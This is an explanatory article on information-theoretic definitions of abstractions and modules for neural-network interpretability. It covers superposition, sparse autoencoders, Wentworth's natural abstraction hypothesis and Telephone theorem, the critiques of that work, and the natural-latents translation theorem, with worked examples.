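# Defining abstractions and modules with information theory, for interpretability

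## Why would interpretability need a formal definition of an abstraction or a module?

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers computed inside the network for a particular input are its activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies how these internal computations relate to the network's behaviour.

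Researchers who have the network itself can read every weight and activation exactly, rerun the network as often as they like and change any number inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this complete low-level knowledge still doesn't explain the network. The variables that matter to its computation are generally not the neurons, and researchers have to posit these variables, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

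*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux, Portet and colleagues, gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. One explanation might be that some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. This explanation names variables, such as whether there is a right angle in a given place, and the parts of the network that compute them. If nothing in the network tracks right angles, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds plausible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists the choice of parts among the field's core open problems.

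An abstraction is a variable that summarises a large number of more detailed ones, as the temperature of a gas summarises the motions of its molecules. A module is a part of a system that exchanges much less information with the rest of the system than flows inside it. Several researchers have tried to make these loose descriptions precise with probability and information theory, so that anyone could check whether a proposed variable or part qualifies.

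### Neurons, features and superposition

The obvious parts are the ones that engineers built in: neurons, layers and attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews why these work poorly as units of analysis. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem. Layers seem too coarse, and some representations may spread over several of them.

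Much recent work therefore looks for features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the strength of the pattern on a given input indicates how strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed this idea and offered an explanation of why single neurons are so hard to interpret. A layer of m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the small networks in the study learned to represent more features than they had dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The paper described it as very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to large ones.

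*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, with one neuron and two features. Let f1 and f2 each equal 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and let the neuron store only the difference h = f1 − f2. A decoder that reads a positive h as "f1 is on" and a negative h as "f2 is on" is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05 it recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half, whatever the value of p, so an analyst who probed this neuron with one would underestimate how well it encodes both features.

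Researchers train sparse autoencoders to undo superposition in real networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list called its dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Many dictionary entries make sense to people. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether these entries are also the units an explanation ought to name. They call such units canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to split further.

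When Leask and colleagues moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some of them improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Larger dictionaries had a different fault: an entry for "Einstein" could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six entries, two of them active at a time, or with nine entries for the combinations, only one active at a time. The penalty therefore favours entries such as "blue square" in a large dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. The random starting point seems to matter less than size in their setting. Shi and colleagues report that two dictionaries of equal size that started from different random numbers agreed closely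 on 94% of the first one's entries.

### What a definition should deliver

Sharkey and colleagues find no satisfying formal definition of a feature, but they say the field can make progress without one because even confused concepts can be useful in practice. The reason to want a definition is to avoid the problems that arise without one.

Some of the usual tests are too easy to pass. To interpret a neuron or a direction, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the top sentences for neurons and directions in the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of random collections of sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but they came at least partly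 from how similar sentences cluster in activation space, and they gave no reason to think that the neuron was a unit of the computation. A definition should come with a test that a random direction would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this demand into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to be falsifiable.

Even stricter tests can leave researchers to choose between explanations by taste. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits, the subnetworks that connect inputs to output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. There were 535.8 on average, so the six hidden neurons had more than 45,000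 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and intervened on the network to test where it might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, though it fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow these to a single explanation. These are toy networks on toy tasks, and Méloux and colleagues allow that the problem might be less severe in large models. They also take seriously the pragmatic reply that several explanations can coexist if each one helps people predict and control the network. That reply works for someone who wants a tool, but it helps less when people disagree about which algorithm the network runs.

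A formal definition can make an analyst's assumptions explicit, though it can't remove the need for judgment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every choice of parts depends on theory. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder relies on the assumption that features are linear and rarely active, even if they believe their features come from the data alone. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) require two modellers to agree on what they observe, on its probabilities and on how to divide it into separate variables, and then ask which of one modeller's concepts must translate into the other's. The analyst still has to choose how to divide the observations, but a critic can see that choice and try another.

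Exact definitions will rarely fit a trained network, so it also matters how far off they are. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This comparison measures how much the predictions worsened, but we can't use it to determine which conclusions about the dictionary entries still hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one only ever interprets a network at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also state how one measures precision, which information theory lets us do in bits.

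### The quantities, on one worked example

Toss a fair coin and call the result S, which is 0 or 1. Two people copy it down, and each of them, independently, gets it wrong 10% of the time. Their copies are X1 and X2. Someone who sees only the copies calls X1 and X2 the observables. S is then a latent variable, or latent: a variable that a model posits to explain the observables and that nobody observes directly. (Papers on sparse autoencoders also use "latent" for a dictionary entry, which is a different thing.)

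The entropy of a variable measures uncertainty about it in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. In the example S, X1 and X2 have 1 bit each. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ P(x,y) log2 P(y|x).

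The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero exactly when Y is a function of X, so a small value means that X nearly determines Y. Someone who has seen X1 can guess S with 90% confidence, which leaves H(S|X1) = −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. Seeing both copies reduces this to about 0.26 bits.

Mutual information counts the bits by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

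I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The two copies agree 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. Knowing X1 therefore leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about X2, and the copies share the other 0.32 bits. Conditional mutual information asks the same question of someone who already knows a third variable:

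I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

The two people make their mistakes independently, so S accounts for all the information the copies share (I(X1;X2|S) = 0). But S is not a natural latent, because a natural latent must be recoverable from either copy alone, and each copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about S.

A Bayes net states this kind of structure as a graph. Arrows run into each variable from its parents, and the graph asserts that the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on the parents only. Here an arrow runs from S to each copy:

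P(S,X1,X2) = P(S) P(X1|S) P(X2|S).

Wentworth and Lorell stress that they use the graph to mean only that this equation holds. Three unrelated coin flips also satisfy it, even though the arrows between them represent no dependence.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero only when P and Q agree. Otherwise it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. Suppose an analyst drops S and models the copies as two independent fair coins.

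| X1, X2 | True probability | Probability if independent | Chance that S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 98.8% |

The divergence between the second and third columns is 0.32 bits, the same as the mutual information of the copies. Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence in this way to measure the error of any graph that holds only approximately. When they write "Y is a function of X" as a graph, the error is H(Y|X). Errors in claims of independence and claims of determination therefore have the same unit, so a proof can add them.

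The last column of the table illustrates a sufficient statistic, which is a summary T(X) that keeps all the information the data contain about a latent. This means that I(S;X|T(X)) = 0, so someone who knows the summary would learn nothing more about S from the full data. The number of 1s among the copies is sufficient here because "0, 1" and "1, 0" leave S equally uncertain, regardless of which person wrote the 1. The summary is only slightly shorter than the data when there are two copies, but with a thousand copies it replaces a thousand bits with a single number between 0 and 1,000, and it starts to look like an abstraction.

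All these quantities describe what someone can learn by watching. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, and the notation do(B=b) marks the difference. Seeing a 1 in the first copy raises the chance of a 1 in the second from 50% to 82%. Erasing the first copy and writing a 1 there, whatever the coin showed, does nothing to the second:

P(X2=1 | X1=1) = 0.82, but P(X2=1 | do(X1=1)) = 0.5.

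Now suppose there is no coin. The first person writes down a random bit, and the second copies it with an 18% chance of error. The four outcomes have exactly the same probabilities as before, so no amount of observing X1 and X2 can distinguish the two models. Models can agree in every prediction and still have completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous, and Wentworth and Lorell start from it. An intervention can distinguish the two models here, because in the second one do(X1=1) raises the chance that X2 is 1 to 82%.

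Interpretability researchers can run such experiments by overwriting an activation and letting the network continue. They also have a particular reason to do so, because the input to an ordinary network determines every activation. Given the whole input, all the entropies inside the network are zero, and no information appears to pass from one part to another. To measure how much information two modules exchange, researchers therefore need a source of uncertainty, either a distribution of inputs or interventions.

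## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and what was first proved about it?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of mind learn and use. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). If he is right, neural networks will often use these summaries too, and people who look inside a network can expect to find variables that match concepts they already have. Information theory doesn't guarantee this, but it offers ways to check whether a proposed variable is a good summary of other variables.

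Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

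Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims about our world, but Wentworth thought of convergence as more mathematical. Ideally, theorems would establish which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, though he expected to need experiments to find out what the theorems should be. He planned to compute the abstractions in simulated worlds, train models on those worlds and see what they learned. His ultimate goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them in a standard form.

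A reader's comment on Wentworth's post separates a weak, "useful" abstraction hypothesis from a strong, "unique" one. The success of science is good evidence that low-dimensional summaries are useful, but rival schools within a science suggest that there can be more than one useful set. The unique version is the one that would make it much easier to align AI with human values.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, give the related example of a rotating gear. One mind might track the gear's speed ω and its temperature T. Another might track only the product ω^α·T^β, for arbitrary powers α and β. Varying the powers smoothly gives infinitely many slightly different abstractions, so the hypothesis must also include the claim that minds settle on a roughly discrete set of them.

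### Information at a distance

Wentworth's first definition of an abstraction was a summary of the information in a system that is relevant far away from it. Suppose X is the detailed state of the system and Y is the state of something distant. A summary F(X) qualifies if X and Y are independent given F(X), which means I(X;Y|F(X)) = 0. For example, a gear consists of many atoms, but we need only its angle to predict the rest of the gearbox.

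"Far away" means many other variables lie in between. Noise in those variables wipes out most of the detail before it reaches distant variables. Chaos also wipes out detail over time. In a box of bouncing molecules, tiny uncertainties about positions and velocities grow until only the conserved quantities (energy, number of molecules and volume) are useful for prediction. Physicists use these same quantities to describe a gas.

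Computing such a summary exactly is #P-hard in general, which means it's at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth therefore began with a simple simulated world, a Bayes net in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise. The net had about 50,000 variables scattered over a plane, with links only between neighbours, so most pairs of variables were many steps apart.

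Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods, with 109 and 129 variables, and computed the matrix of covariances between them. In a linear Gaussian world, one neighbourhood carries information about the other only through this matrix, and a summary needs as many variables as the matrix has nonzero singular values. The four largest singular values were roughly 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Wentworth counted at most seven that could differ from zero. He thought the true number was probably three, because the rest were so small relative to the largest that they might be rounding errors.

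He then repeated the calculation with the first neighbourhood and a third one elsewhere. About three summary variables again sufficed, and two of them were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. Nearly the same summary of the first neighbourhood therefore worked for both of the other neighbourhoods. When he enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the size of the summary didn't, so the summary was not just a list of the boundary variables.

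This is encouraging for abstractability, but Wentworth built the simulated world himself, and the result depends on how its variables are connected. When he linked them at random, so that any two were only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched one another only some of the time. The linear approximation also rules out chaotic systems such as the gas, and Chan, Lang and Jenner report that it did not work as a way to compute abstractions more generally. The simulation did not test the other two claims, because it contained no learner and no human concepts.

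### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth's next result, *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), was much more general. He named it after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem concerns a Markov chain M0 → M1 → M2 → …, a sequence of variables in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. M0 is the original message, and Mt is what the player at position t hears.

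We get such a chain from a physical system by drawing nested boundaries around it. Each boundary has to be a Markov blanket, meaning that what is inside is independent of what is outside, given the variables on the boundary. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through one layer of air after another. The boundaries can also be in time, such as successive snapshots of all the molecules in a gas.

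Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a full formal proof, for variables that are either discrete or have a probability density. Let

ft(Mt) = P(M0 | Mt)

be the whole probability distribution over the original message for someone who has heard Mt. The theorem has two parts:

- P(M0 | Mt) = P(M0 | ft(Mt)), so ft(Mt) is a sufficient statistic for M0.
- ft(Mt) converges in probability as t grows, so players far down the line all end up with nearly the same distribution over M0.

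The first part follows almost directly from the definition of ft. For the second, note that I(M0;Mt) can never rise along the chain, because each player learns about M0 only through the player before. It can't fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite it must approach a limit. Beyond some point, all the remaining losses together are smaller than any threshold ε we choose:

I(M0;Mt) − I(M0;Mt+k) = I(M0;Mt | Mt+k) < ε.

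Someone who has heard the later message would therefore learn almost nothing more about M0 from the earlier one, so P(M0 | Mt, Mt+k) ≈ P(M0 | Mt+k). The later message depends on M0 only through the earlier one, so the left-hand side equals P(M0 | Mt). Hence ft(Mt) ≈ ft+k(Mt+k).

If a step loses no information, the two sides are exactly equal with probability 1. Leon Lang's note *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* contains the exact version for variables with finitely many values: two successive messages carry equally many bits about M0 if and only if they always lead to the same distribution over M0. Wentworth calls this equality between neighbouring layers a deterministic constraint. His slogan for the theorem is that information that is not perfectly conserved is completely lost.

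We can see this in a chain whose state is a pair of bits, both starting as fair coin tosses. Each step copies one bit perfectly and flips the other with probability 10%. After t steps, the noisy bit matches its original value with probability (1 + 0.8^t)/2.

| Steps | Information left in the copied bit | Chance that the noisy bit is still right | Information left in the noisy bit |
|---|---|---|---|
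| 1 | 1 bit | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 55% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 1 bit | 51% | 0.0001 bits |

After ten steps, the distribution over the original pair assigns probability 1 to the copied bit's value and is close to 50–50 on the noisy bit. In the limit, it depends only on the copied bit. The deterministic constraint is that the copied bit has the same value in every layer.

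Information can also survive when no single variable is a faithful copy. In an example from *The Telephone Theorem*, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. After t rounds, each piece has accumulated t independent errors, so any single piece eventually becomes useless as a record of the original. But the error in the average of all 2^t pieces has variance σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^t), which never exceeds σ². The average carries the information about the original length, and it changes less and less from one round to the next.

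One reader of the post gave an "uncharitable summary" of the theorem: you can replace a message with the distribution it implies, which is close to a tautology, and you can't keep losing information forever. I(M0;Mt) does have to level off, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the conserved quantities in a given system. Wentworth wanted something like pressure or an average length, and P(M0 | Mt) is much more unwieldy. The same reader noticed that the theorem holds M0 fixed and moves only the other end of the chain. It therefore doesn't show that one summary of a nearby object is enough for every distant thing we might want to predict. The simulation gave some evidence for that, but only in a linear Gaussian world.

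### What form does a small summary take?

Wentworth hoped to say more about the form of these summaries by extending a theorem that Koopman, Pitman and Darmois published independently in 1935 and 1936. It deals with estimating some parameters Θ from independent samples. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, we need only the mean and variance of the sample, two numbers, no matter how many samples there are. Under certain regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size like this exists only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

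P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi)] · Π h(Xi).

Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data and the parameters interact only in the exponent, through the sum Σ g(Xi), which is the summary.

The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem drops the requirement that the samples be independent. Chan, Lang and Jenner state it for n continuous variables whose distribution, given Θ, is a product of factors ψi, where each factor involves only a small group of variables XNi. Suppose there is a sufficient statistic for Θ with D dimensions, where D is much smaller than n. Then

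P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[U(Θ) · Σ gi(XNi)] · h(X) · Π ψi(XNi|Θ),

where the sum runs over the ordinary factors and the last product runs over some exceptional ones, which can have any form. If each variable interacts directly with few others, there are few exceptions. With at most k other variables in each variable's Markov blanket, fewer than k²D variables are exceptional. For k = 6 and a three-dimensional summary, that is fewer than 108, even in a system of a million variables.

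So if a small summary exists, nearly every variable contributes to it by simple addition, as each molecule does to the total energy of a gas. This would make abstractions much easier to store or search for, because a list of things to add up is much simpler than an arbitrary probability distribution. But the theorem assumes that a small summary exists, so it can't be evidence that small summaries are common. It also assumes that the summary is a reasonably smooth function of the data. Without that assumption, limiting the summary's dimension wouldn't limit how much information it holds, since the digits of one real number can encode a thousand others.

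There was also a gap between this theorem and abstractions, because the theorem is about estimating parameters and Wentworth wanted a result about parts of a system that carry information about one another. In 2022 he thought he had a proof, but he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that it was wrong and that he put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%.

### The redundant information hypothesis

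To use the Telephone theorem, someone has to choose the boundaries, and different boundaries can lead to different abstractions. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth tried to define abstractions without choosing boundaries. He proposed that an abstraction is information you could get from many different parts of a system. For example, you can estimate how fast a gear turns from any small patch of it, but to find the velocity of one particular atom, you have to look at that atom.

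The test for redundancy is to destroy parts of the system and see what can be rebuilt. Start with the observables X1, …, Xn. Pick one at random, erase its value and draw a new value from its distribution given all the others. Repeat this many times. Whatever the final state still reveals about the initial state must have been present in more than one place, so the amount of redundant information is

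I(X⁰; X^∞),

where X⁰ is the initial state and X^∞ is the state after indefinitely many redraws. Statisticians know the procedure as Gibbs sampling.

The two noisy copies of a coin toss from the earlier example agree 82% of the time. If we redraw the first copy from the second, then the second from the first, and so on, every redraw adds an 18% chance of a flip. This is another game of Telephone, and the information about the toss eventually disappears. With a thousand copies, about 900 of them correct, we can erase one and the other 999 still make it obvious how the coin landed, so the redrawn copy is as likely to be correct as the old one was. The result of the toss then survives for an astronomically long time, but not forever, so the definition works cleanly only with infinitely many variables or with perfect copies.

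Chan, Lang and Jenner use the name "redundant information hypothesis" for the claim that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. They distinguish it from the universality hypothesis, that many minds learn similar abstractions, because either could be true without the other. The redundant information hypothesis also doesn't imply that every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. For example, a gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, and so is any odd mixture of the two, but nobody expects the mixture to be a natural concept.

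Wentworth argued that redundant information includes whatever survives in a game of Telephone. Redrawing one variable disturbs at most one layer of the chain. The layers further out still determine the limiting distribution, so it doesn't change. Wentworth described his proofs as having "physics-level rigor" and expected them to contain subtle errors that a patient mathematician could repair. When Chan, Lang and Jenner went through this argument a year later, they could offer only a sketch and weren't sure that a proof was possible.

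### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

Their most serious objection is that the theorems don't support the main claims of the hypothesis. Abstractability requires the summaries to be small, and the Telephone theorem doesn't show that they are. A chain that perfectly copies a million bits satisfies the theorem but compresses nothing. Wentworth had described the claim about low-dimensional summaries as more or less proved, but he conceded the point in his reply to the critique. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had assumed from his experience of physics that there would be few deterministic constraints. In hindsight he thought this was arguably not true in general. Abstractability is still supported by the evidence he started from, which is that gases, gears and most of science do seem to allow small summaries.

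Convergence has even less mathematical support, since none of these theorems includes a learner. A theorem about convergence would have to account for what a system can learn from limited data and computation.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that information theory doesn't account for how a system encodes information. For example, a cryptographic function can scramble its input in a way that is reversible in principle but practically impossible to undo. The output contains all the information in the input, so the two are equivalent by any measure of mutual information, yet nobody could use one in place of the other. Two networks could therefore share an abstraction in this sense without anyone being able to translate between them. Wentworth agreed completely and said that encoding had been his main project for the past month.

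Wentworth conceded less on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a room, their positions contain redundant information, because each position reveals the side. The particles' centre of mass and the distance between them may contain none. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that no sensible description would mix the states of five patches of space that are far apart. How we describe each patch internally makes no difference to the definitions. One critic replied that the centre of mass of many particles mixes distant variables in this way and is reasonable to track. That seems right to me for physics, and the problem is probably worse for neural networks, because superposition spreads features over many neurons and there is no physical space to determine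 which neurons belong together.

The critics also worried that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test an empirical hypothesis, there had been no major test. He replied that he had run some simple checks the previous summer on networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when he expected to learn something from them. For the details he was still unsure of, he said, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. He similarly defended his informal style by saying that premature formality tends to make an argument easier to defend without making it more likely to be true. This is a reasonable way to look for a theory, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging it. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the first full formalisation of the Telephone theorem about a year and a half after it was made public.

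Wentworth and his critics also disagreed about what interpretability lacks. The critics thought existing work already connects a network's internals to the world, because we understand the inputs and can test what an activation means by tracing how the network transforms them. Wentworth replied that a neural network is a circuit with inputs we understand, so if that were enough, there would be no problem left to solve. He thought the method works for small circuits such as edge detectors but fails in later layers. One critic accepted this and suggested that if an analyst could first use a theory of abstraction to find a part of the network that is a natural abstraction, a few examples that activate it might be enough to identify the concept. The BERT experiment showed why examples alone are not enough, since people found patterns in them even for random directions.

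The remaining objection is that the theorems describe infinite distances, whereas the abstractions we care about apply at finite ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but is irrelevant in another galaxy. In the two-bit chain, suppose each step flips the noisy bit with probability 0.1%. After ten steps the bit still carries 0.92 bits of information, and for most purposes we would want to call it an abstraction. After a thousand steps it carries about 0.013 bits, and in the limit it carries none, so the Telephone theorem puts it in the same class as the bit that vanished almost at once.

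Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this point more strongly in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He complained that the theorem applies only to the infinite case, and that its conclusion there is not the limit of any sensible claim about finite cases. He also thought that the interesting part of the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem followed rather trivially from an overly strong assumption. Wentworth had told him that the field was at an early stage and the mathematics was merely suggestive, but Soares still felt that Wentworth had oversold his results.

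I think Soares is slightly too harsh about the finite case. A chain that starts with 100 bits about M0, however long it is, can't have more than 1,000 steps that each lose at least 0.1 bits. But this is a weak guarantee, because a long run of smaller losses can still destroy all the information, as the slowly decaying bit shows. Wentworth agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner that finite approximations were the right way forward and said he had been working on them for a couple of months. In May 2023 he proposed a replacement for the Telephone theorem in *The Lightcone Theorem*. He and Lorell later moved to natural latents, whose definition applies to a finite number of observables and allows for errors measured in bits.

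## When is one agent's concept guaranteed to translate into another's?

Wentworth and Lorell treat abstraction as a translation problem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X1 and X2, which could be two regions of space or two moments in time. Their models agree on the distribution P(X1,X2), so no data about these observables could favour either model. But Alice explains the observables with a latent A, and Bob explains them with a latent B, which may be very different. Alice wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, so that anyone who knows B could work out A. Since she doesn't know which latent Bob uses, the guarantee has to hold for every latent he might use.

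Bob's latent has to meet some condition, because nobody could infer anything from a latent that never varied. Wentworth and Lorell require both latents to account for all the dependence between X1 and X2, which modellers usually want anyway. Suppose a doctor posits a disease to explain why two symptoms tend to occur together. If one symptom still predicts the other among patients who have the disease, then the disease doesn't fully explain why they occur together.

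In interpretability, Alice could be a researcher and Bob a neural network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) presents the theory as a way to connect a network's internal model to a person's. The theory is attractive because Alice would learn something about what must be inside Bob mostly by checking her own concept.

### Mediators and redunds

A mediator is a latent M given which the observables are independent:

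P(X1,X2|M) = P(X1|M) P(X2|M).

For example, rolls of a die with unknown bias are independent given the bias. If the equation holds only approximately, the mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the distribution given by the equation's right-hand side. For two observables, it equals I(X1;X2|M), the number of bits of dependence that remain between X1 and X2 once M is known.

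A redund is a latent R that we can work out from either observable alone:

R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

If the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bike, the bike's colour is a redund to the extent that each patch alone reveals it. For two observables X1 and X2, the redundancy error of a redund R is the larger of H(R|X1) and H(R|X2).

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. X1 is a mediator, because someone who knows X1 has nothing more to learn about it from X2. A constant is a redund, because we know its value without looking at anything. So a mediator can contain any amount of irrelevant detail, and a redund can leave out any amount of shared information. A natural latent has to be both, which rules out these trivial solutions.

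The standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let X1 and X2 be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks, each with a huge number of molecules. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately a redund. Chaos scrambles everything else, so the chunks are approximately independent given the temperature, which makes the temperature approximately a mediator too. Wentworth and Lorell varied this example in an earlier version of the theory. Whether the gas is above 50°C is a redund but omits most of what the chunks share. The temperature, the pressure and an unrelated die roll together form a mediator, but the die roll is superfluous.

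### Why a mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is a redund over the same observables, then R is a function of M. Intuitively, X1 and X2 share information only through M, so any information fully present in both must also be in M.

The exact version has a short proof:

1. Fix any value m of the mediator. Given M = m, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too.
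2. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are both equal to R, so R is independent of itself given M = m.
3. For any value r, this means P(R=r|m) = P(R=r|m)². A probability that equals its own square is 0 or 1.
4. So R has only one possible value for each m, and M determines it.

For the approximate version, write ε_med for the mediation error of M and ε_red for the redundancy error of R. We want to bound H(R|M), the uncertainty about the redund for someone who knows the mediator. This person could learn about R from X1, so we split the uncertainty into what X1 would remove and what it would leave:

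H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|M,X1).

The last term is at most H(R|X1), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. It is therefore at most ε_red. For the other term, note that R and X2 together tell us at least as much about X1 as R alone does:

I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X2;X1|M) + I(R;X1|M,X2).

The first term on the right is ε_med. The second is at most H(R|X2), since nobody can learn more from R than the uncertainty they had about it, so it is at most ε_red as well. Adding up, we get

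H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell derive the same bound by manipulating graphs. They start from the graph in which M has arrows to X1 and X2, then attach a copy of R to each observable, adding one redundancy error. They conclude from the resulting graph that M separates the two copies of R.

In a numerical example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is an approximate redund, because the second batch usually has the same median. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

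Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the bias has roughly a 6% chance of being so close to one half that the median is like a coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty.

The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

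### From the theorem to translation

If Alice's latent A is natural, it is both a mediator and a redund. Every mediator determines every redund, so every mediator determines A, and A determines every redund. A is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund. If B is also natural, A and B determine each other, so they are the same variable with different labels for its values. In the approximate case, the same bound applies in each direction.

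This gives Alice her guarantee, because Bob's latent is a mediator and so determines A. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: if A is a mediator and every latent Bob might use determines it, then A must be natural. Bob could use either X1 or X2 itself as his latent, so A must be a function of each. This makes A a redund as well as a mediator, and therefore natural. We can't drop the assumption that A is a mediator, because a constant is a function of everything Bob might use but explains nothing.

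The converse is a strong result, but it depends on allowing Bob to store the raw data as his concept. If we knew that Bob had limited memory, for example, we could rule out some latents of this kind, and more of Alice's concepts might then be guaranteed to translate. Natural latents are the only concepts guaranteed to translate for every possible Bob, but other concepts may still translate into those of the agents we are likely to encounter.

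The guarantee can hold even if Bob never computes A or represents it separately. If he stores all of X1, then A is a function of his latent only because it is a function of the data. The function may also be hard to find or compute, so the 2023 objection about scrambled encodings still applies. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

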